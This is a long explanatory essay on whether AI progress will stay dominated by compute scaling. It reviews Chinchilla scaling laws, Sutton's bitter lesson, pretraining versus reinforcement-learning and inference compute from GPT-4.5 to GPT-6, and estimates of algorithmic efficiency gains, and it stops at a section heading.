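# Will AI progress stay dominated by compute scaling? Evidence from AI, the early internet and earlier changes of technology

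## What compute scaling is and what it would take to displace it

Compute scaling is the practice of improving artificial intelligence (AI) by using more computation to train it. Developers have relied on it since about 2012, and the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than a thousand times what a leading language model used in 2022. Many researchers expect further increases to keep producing better systems. Others think the current method will stop producing gains and a different one will replace it, perhaps quickly. The dispute is hard to settle without separating the several claims that both sides call "scaling".

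### What more compute buys

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers through a loop, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* The model starts with random parameters. It makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong the prediction was, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower that score, after which the loop repeats. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind today's chatbots, is trained this way on text. It receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and the training text can include a good part of the internet.

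Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step). For the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most LLMs, the count is simple. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reckoned that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is

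C ≈ 6ND

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this shortcut with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

More compute allows a larger model, more training text, or both. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of the extra compute for size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group did not count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. To test its conclusion, Hoffmann's group compared a new model, Chinchilla, with an existing one, Gopher,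 which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The group used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### The scaling law

Behind the advice stands a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens. A and B set the scale of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

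The reducible error is the sum of the shortfalls from model size and training data. For Gopher, the formula gives about 0.05 from size and 0.25 from data, or 0.30 in total, so Gopher was already big enough but had far too little training text. For Chinchilla, it gives 0.08 from size and 0.16 from data, or about 0.25 in total.

If a developer splits compute between parameters and tokens as well as possible, the two shortfalls keep a fixed ratio as compute grows, and the reducible error falls as compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives this. With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α + β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Since 10^−0.154 is 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 30 percent, using 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. If the reducible error started at 0.25, it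 drops to 0.18, and the total loss goes from 1.94 to 1.87. Another tenfold increase takes the reducible error to 0.12. Halving the reducible error takes about ninety times the compute.

Later fits gave different values. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. The 2022 fitting software had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to different text, with the two exponents forced to be equal, and got 0.353 for both. With either fit, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, and halving that error takes roughly fifty times the compute.

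Chinchilla's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better than its exponents. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the original models' parameter counts, which differ by up to 15 percent, and the best ratio stayed near 20 under all three. That ratio is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a small model costs less to run afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

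Long-range forecasts from the formula are much less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted it to the smaller of the original Chinchilla runs, and its predictions for runs up to fifty times larger were noticeably worse than the fit. Some of the error may come from the formula's form, which treats model size and data as acting separately. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) added one exponent to link them. This cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent on the paper's own data, but it barely helped on a second dataset.

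Many different curves fit the same training results. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and extended the fitted curves to 300 times the largest run in each. Among fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Careless fitting accounts for some of that spread, but in an artificial example two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed 75-fold. There is therefore very good evidence that loss falls with compute, but poor evidence for any particular loss at, say, 10^30 FLOP.

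### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The case for betting on compute also rests on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods able to exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His explanation is that researchers plan a project as though the available computation were fixed, so building in their own expertise looks like the best way to make progress. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a project, much more becomes available. By then the built-in expertise has made the system complicated and hard to scale up.

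Sutton gave four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had been encoding human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

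Sutton chose these cases, and the essay doesn't count the compute-hungry approaches that failed. The vision networks also kept some built-in structure (Sutton mentions convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image), so human design still had some value. Nor does the essay endorse LLMs in particular. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited compute, and in every one of his cases an established method lost to another. Someone who expects LLMs to be displaced next could therefore cite the essay in support.

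The scaling hypothesis goes further, holding that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms, given enough scale and varied enough experience. The writer Gwern set it out in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI's GPT-3, a model 117 times larger than its predecessor, proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the hypothesis into a weak version, that loss falls as a power of compute, and a strong version, that new abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. The weak version is testable, since the curve could flatten, but they argue that the strong version is not, because its supporters never specify which abilities will appear or when. That is a fair complaint about forecasts of particular skills, but a company deciding whether to pay for a bigger training run needs only a reasonable expectation that the bigger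 model will be more useful overall.

### Three claims that people confuse

"Scaling works" can mean any of these:

- Compute explains most of the progress AI has made so far.
- Today's method, the LLM, will go on improving as developers give it more compute.
- Whatever replaces LLMs will also need great amounts of compute.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) stages a debate between an invented believer and an invented skeptic, and gives a 70 percent probability that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware will together produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do most human intellectual work) by 2040. That estimate covers futures in which most of the progress comes from compute as well as futures in which most of it comes from new algorithms, so it can't be read as a forecast about compute alone.

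Even if compute drove the past decade of progress, LLMs could still stall for lack of data. Once D stops growing, the term B/D^β stops shrinking, however large N becomes. Patel's skeptic estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more text than exists. That estimate predates the reasoning models described below, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

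Even if better data, rather than more compute, turned out to be the main cause of past progress, a larger training run would still beat a smaller one on the same data, and LLMs could keep improving with compute for years. A contributor to the opinion newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, writing in a personal capacity, estimates that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, and thinks most of this might come from better data.

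LLMs could also hit a limit while compute stays as valuable as ever. Sutton's history would lead us to expect this. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that if LLMs stop improving, the leading laboratories will spend a few confused months trying alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and scaling will then resume from where it left off.

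A successor to LLMs that needs very little compute would hurt compute scaling most. People learn to reason from far less text than an LLM sees, so such a successor is at least conceivable, and it could overtake LLMs even while they were still improving. But a method that matches today's models with little compute might do better still with a thousand times the hardware, and a laboratory that owned the hardware would surely try. A better method is enough to displace LLMs, but it would displace compute scaling only if it gained so little from extra compute that owning more was no longer an advantage. None of Sutton's four cases ended that way, though he was not looking for cases that did.

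### How big a change counts as a new paradigm

A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic approach, within which a field makes its ordinary improvements. Paradigms sit inside one another, so the question "will there be a new paradigm?" has no single answer. Astral Codex Ten describes them as an evolutionary tree, where the question becomes how far back one must go to find the common ancestor of LLMs and some future system.

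Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write out long chains of working before they answer, were a relatively small change. They kept the Transformer but changed how developers finish training it and how much compute it uses to answer. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, was a larger change. It gave neural networks a new internal layout but kept the basic way of training them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was more fundamental still. It took its modern form around 2010, and in fields such as vision it replaced features that people had designed by hand.

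If a change the size of reasoning models counts as a paradigm shift, AI went through one in 2024 and compute scaling easily survived it. Critics of LLMs usually have a larger change in mind. According to the essay, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without LLMs, whereas the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun's version would end the dominance of LLMs but could easily leave the demand for compute intact. The effect of Marcus's version on that demand is less certain, because it depends on what is combined with deep learning.

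The expected wait also depends on the size of the change. Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will, at the median, last T more. That gives a median wait of nine years for a change as large as the Transformer and sixteen for one as large as deep learning. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the change comes within T/3 years, which is about three years for the first and five for the second. This evidence is thin, because it uses only one interval for each kind of change and ignores the state of the research. It is still enough to show that believing LLMs are not the final method gives little support to believing AGI is decades away.

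The early internet grew for two decades before it mattered to the economy, and people cite it as proof that a technology can look marginal until shortly before it is everywhere. Its history can help us assess whether an obscure AI method could overtake LLMs in the same way, and how long the economic effects would take.

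## What more compute buys in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can use compute on an LLM in pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Hoffmann's scaling law covers only this stage. In RL, which follows, the model tries tasks and a learning algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it takes far more compute when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. From late 2024, the leading laboratories put much of their new effort into RL and inference. The training runs behind the best models grew little for about a year, and some journalists reported that scaling was dead.

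### Pretraining from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI gave each generation about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got only about ten times as much as GPT-4. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster of chips could supply that much compute, so the company had to spread the training run over several. GPT-4.5 cost customers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

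Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 disappointed customers, but it seems to be about as good as the scaling trend predicts. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates that trend from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, which left little time for training methods to improve, so the differences in their benchmark scores come mostly from compute. Extending the trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute gives roughly the scores GPT-4.5 achieved, or slightly lower ones. People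 who hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting the results of a hundredfold increase. The test is lenient, though, because GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4 and must have gained something from better algorithms and data, so it should have scored above the trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it easier to compare models from different years. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. As Globaïa explains, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch also refits the index as results come in, which can change old scores by a few points.

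In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 138, higher than any earlier model without long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, can reason at length and scores 142. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars and took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Epoch's rough guess for GPT-4.5's training cost is a few hundred million dollars.

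GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an outside estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's explanation is that spending on RL had come to improve models more than the same spending on pretraining. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including RL. With the new reasoning techniques, they could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million.

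OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, when Anthropic was ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI calculation) at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months.

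Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that experienced testers generally agreed the new model was an incremental improvement. It was incremental compared with OpenAI's o3, which had come out four months earlier and scores 147 on the ECI, but GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4. Users saw the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in many small steps, but Epoch AI found that both it and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were dramatic on the benchmarks people cared about at each time.

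Meanwhile, training compute for frontier language models has kept growing about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Epoch lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 scores 147, three points below GPT-5, so for a while the largest runs weren't producing the best models.

Larger pretraining runs became prominent again in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, without releasing it to the public. Outside analysts have to estimate its training compute from the hardware, and they put it somewhere near 10^27 FLOP. One estimate assumes that a third of the roughly 500,000 chips in a data center Amazon built for Anthropic ran for three months at 30 percent of their top speed, which gives 5 × 10^26. Another assumes 300,000 chips at 40 percent and arrives at 1.3 × 10^27. The share of the chips,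 the length of the run and the efficiency are all guesses, so "near 10^27" could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the higher figure is right, the run came sooner than You expected, since he had forecast none of that size until 2027.

Some published compute estimates can't be used to test whether more compute produces better benchmark scores, because they were inferred from those scores. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes several whose compute Epoch estimated this way, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

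OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra. It described the training run as its largest yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive says in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that 400,000 are planned for what comes next. Total FLOP can't be calculated from the number of chips alone, because it also depends on how long and how efficiently they ran.

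It is hard to tell how much the extra pretraining helped. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above the company's best model of two months earlier, a gain that would have taken about six months at Anthropic's previous rate. But Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers and gave no details, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the larger run from that of better methods. On Epoch's index, however, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's June 2026 announcement placed in the same class as Mythos, scores 162.5, close to the trend line's 162 for its release date.

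Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2025), "There's no bend in the scaling laws." He was raising a great deal of money for data centers at the time, so his statement alone is weak evidence, but neither GPT-4.5 nor the models of 2026 give good reason to think he was wrong.

### How reasoning models work and how fast they spread

A pretrained model can write out the steps of a solution, though often badly. To improve it, developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores them. In a common version, the learning algorithm raises the probability of every token in the attempts that scored above the average for that problem and lowers it for the tokens in the rest. After many rounds, the model more often uses methods that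 tend to produce right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Because the model doesn't need human-written reasoning to copy, it can find solutions that no human wrote down.

A model learns less per unit of compute in reinforcement learning (RL) than in pretraining. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in RL the model may write thousands of tokens and get back only a pass or a fail, with no indication of which step was wrong.

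Training of this kind also makes it worthwhile to have the model generate more reasoning before it answers. By Kaplan's count, each token a model generates takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so an answer with thirty times as many tokens takes about thirty times as much compute. Performance typically rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the score of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, rose from about 20 percent to 80 percent with a hundred times more inference compute. Each tenfold increase produced about half of that rise, though the second required ten times as much extra compute as the first.

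OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, and three other leading developers copied the idea within five and a half months. Google released a "thinking" version of Gemini that December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. Epoch simplifies by treating every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, but reasoning models have set every record score on its index since September 2024.

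### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this new source of progress was close to running out. He noted that RL makes a model somewhat better at a fixed length of answer and also enables it to make good use of a much longer one. In an early comparison, most of the improvement came from the longer answers, which were about thirty times the original length. The RL had added only about 1 percent to the cost of training, but the developer pays for the thirtyfold increase in inference every time somebody uses the model that way.

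Ord then compared the slopes in the charts OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, whereas a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this reasonably well, as the score rises from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing RL compute tenfold helps about as much as tripling inference compute.

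To compare RL with pretraining, he used earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL takes twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so matching one full GPT generation through RL alone would take about a millionfold increase in RL compute.

RL had still improved models with little extra compute, because it started from almost none. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and raises RL compute tenfold with each row. By Ord's rule, each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement.

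| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which puts it in the third row. The next tenfold step would multiply the whole training bill by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord calculated that getting a full GPT generation's improvement out of RL from there would take a million times Grok 4's training compute, or about five years of the world's electricity. He thought that pretraining had stalled as well. That left longer reasoning, which gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent, and he expected slower progress as a result.

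Epoch had also concluded, a month earlier, that RL compute couldn't keep growing at its recent pace, which by one estimate was tenfold every four months. At that pace it would go from 1 percent of pretraining compute to equality in eight months. But Epoch thought tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while on Ord's figures tripling RL compute is only as useful as increasing pretraining compute about 1.4-fold. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Epoch's estimate is based largely on the first move from ordinary models to reasoning models, where the gains were largest, and Ord's slope is for further increases. Neither estimate rests on much data. Ord's comes mainly from one company's charts of one mathematics competition, and the o1 charts have no numbers on the compute axis. He did find the same three-to-one pattern in how many tokens o1,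 o3 and GPT-5 needed to reach equal scores on some other benchmarks, although he had to infer how much RL each had received.

Other critics rejected the premise that pretraining had stalled. They argued that the returns had hardly worsened, and that GPT-4.5 looked poor because people compared it with models that had been through RL and because it was a tenfold increase in compute rather than a hundredfold one. They pointed to the much larger data centers under construction and expected pretraining to resume, and the models of 2026 support their view.

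Falling prices also make the recurring cost of long reasoning less of an obstacle. Epoch finds that the price of running an LLM at a fixed level of performance falls by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on that level. Even at the slowest rate, an answer that costs thirty times too much today would become affordable in about eighteen months.

Ord's expectation of slower progress has not held up so far. The record ECI score was 150 when he wrote and 162 by the following June, a slightly faster rise than the trend. His analysis of RL may still be right, because RL was no longer the only part of training that was growing. His analysis gives good reason to doubt that a laboratory could keep up this pace by expanding RL on a fixed base model.

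### Capability on the Epoch index

Since September 2024 the record score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning over the two years to February 2025. Scores also jumped when reasoning models arrived. On the day of o1's preview, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was nearly 5 points above its line for other models, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

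The speed-up is real but may not be general. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, repeatedly fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later models. On the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the length of task that a model can complete half the time, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and laboratories hadn't aimed their RL at that kind of task. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

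No one can attribute the faster rate to RL alone, because within the same few months that developers increased RL, they also let models write out their reasoning and used more compute for inference.

Epoch took the data for its trend line on September 1, 2026, when the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. The line had reached 165, so the record was about two months behind. The gap is small, given that records come in steps while the line rises every day. The data also predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later. Epoch AI (2026) still gave the rate as 14 points a year in a summary of AI trends updated on November 5.

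### What grew in 2025 when training runs did not

The index rose in 2025 at close to its usual rate, from 143 for the full version of o1 in December 2024 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. But in September 2025 Epoch noted that most of the best models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If they had kept up with the largest runs, which grew fivefold a year, they would have used more than twenty times GPT-4's compute after two years.

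AI's improvement that year still relied on more compute, but those comparisons count only the final training run, which had become a poor guide to the total compute behind a model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which also covers experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Final runs are the smaller part of such budgets. Epoch AI found the same at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending before going public. Compute for RL was growing very fast but from a tiny base, so it added little to the totals, and inference compute doesn't count as training. Efficiency gains also contributed to the improvement.

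### A new place to spend compute

Whether the move to RL was a change of paradigm depends partly on how narrowly one defines the word. Wildeford describes the 2023 paradigm as making models bigger and training them with more data and compute. Another approach did replace that one for about a year. The move was also a deeper change, since a model that learns from its own attempts is no longer limited to imitating human text, and the rate of progress on the main index more than doubled.

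Most of the method, including pretraining on text, stayed the same, however. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use base models from the time of GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI made its 2025 advances by training an old kind of base model in a new way and then running it for longer before it answers.

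Laboratories found a new place to spend compute in RL and inference. They moved money there while both were cheap, then went back to larger pretraining runs as RL became expensive and new data centers opened, and demand for chips never fell during these shifts. A reasoning model does more of both learning and search, the two methods Sutton favored.

The episode does count against the simplest version of the scaling view, in which the laboratory with the largest training run has the best model. GPT-4.5 performed worse than a model that probably cost several times less to train. That did OpenAI little lasting harm, because it had invented reasoning models. Its rivals copied them within months, and a laboratory that had put all its chips into pretraining could have switched them to RL just as quickly.

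## How much of AI progress comes from compute

A laboratory can make a better model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Researchers express improvements in efficiency as a multiple, so a new method that matches an old model with a third of the compute has an efficiency gain of three. Most papers call these gains algorithmic progress, though they usually include the effect of better training data.

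A training run's effective compute is the compute it would have needed with the methods of some starting year. It equals the run's actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since that year. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and another with 10^26 in 2025, and that efficiency triples each year. Compute has grown tenfold and efficiency ninefold, so the second model's effective compute is 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 90 times the first's. Because the two factors multiply, people usually divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of 10 and 9 are 1 and 0.95, so compute gets 51 percent of the credit and efficiency gets 49 percent.

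This arithmetic assumes that an efficiency gain is as large for a small run as for a big one. That is probably false for the most important gain of the past decade.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known measurement comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the same few collections of text. They then supposed that parameters and training tokens become more valuable every year:

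N_eff = N·e^(at) and D_eff = D·e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since the start, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Ho's group replaced N and D in Hoffmann's scaling law with these quantities and fitted a and b to the data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even when actual compute stays the same. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

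Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often cite this figure for 2012–2023, the span of the data. Training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth.

The estimated 22,000-fold gain is sensitive to small changes in the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of eight months gives a gain of only about 12,000-fold, while seven and a half months gives about 22,000-fold. Ho's group also points out that no comparison in its data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

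The paper also divides the credit using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds across every possible order of adding them. By this method, larger models and datasets produced 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and greater efficiency produced the other 5 to 40 percent. The split depends on the models compared. Scale accounts for 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and 93 percent from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

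### Which inventions made the difference

If efficiency really improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older design and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

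Most of the differences were small. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, to an earlier point in each layer. Simplifying normalization gave 1.09. A modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave 1.67, a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The schedule for changing the learning rate made almost no difference.

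The gains also overlapped. Separate tests of the components that a modern Transformer adds to or changes from an early one predicted a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but reverting them all together showed a gain of only 1.33. At this scale, the total gain from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design that the Transformer replaced in language modeling, to a modern Transformer was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

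Some improvements were impractical to test on small models, so Gundlach's group took estimates from other research. These were a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each token, about 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including them brings the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

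The group found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. It subtracted 1.9 from each loss, as the part no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the rest. This reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute. To reach the same loss, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, by 10^0.39, or roughly 2.4. In the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at one level of loss and 29 times as much at a lower one.

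The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with compute. The gain from the newer components grows little, if at all, since a Transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093.

Gundlach's group identified one other scale-dependent improvement, the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. Following Kaplan's advice wastes little compute at moderate scale but more and more in larger runs. The group calculated this gain rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that developers had been following Kaplan, and it uses the 2022 constants that Besiroglu's group later corrected.

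Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. But 22,000 is still 6.5 times that total, and better data or many small inventions could make up the difference.

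The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than that of the largest runs. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent wider or narrower, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Very few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might also give them a steeper curve. The total of 3,360 is therefore a rough guess. The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported, because it appeared within the range of the experiments and because Droppo and Elibol had found the same thing in speech models in 2021. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach's group tried.

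Scale dependence makes yearly rates of progress hard to interpret. If a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers differed only in having more compute each year, their efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2. The growth in the first measurement would come from an old invention helping more in larger runs, not from any new invention.

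Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on growing compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute, and at 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, the amount needed for a given result would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that slower gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. The essay also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One puts the advantage at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20, but if either is right, even more of the past gain depended on scale.

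### Compute at the frontier and below it

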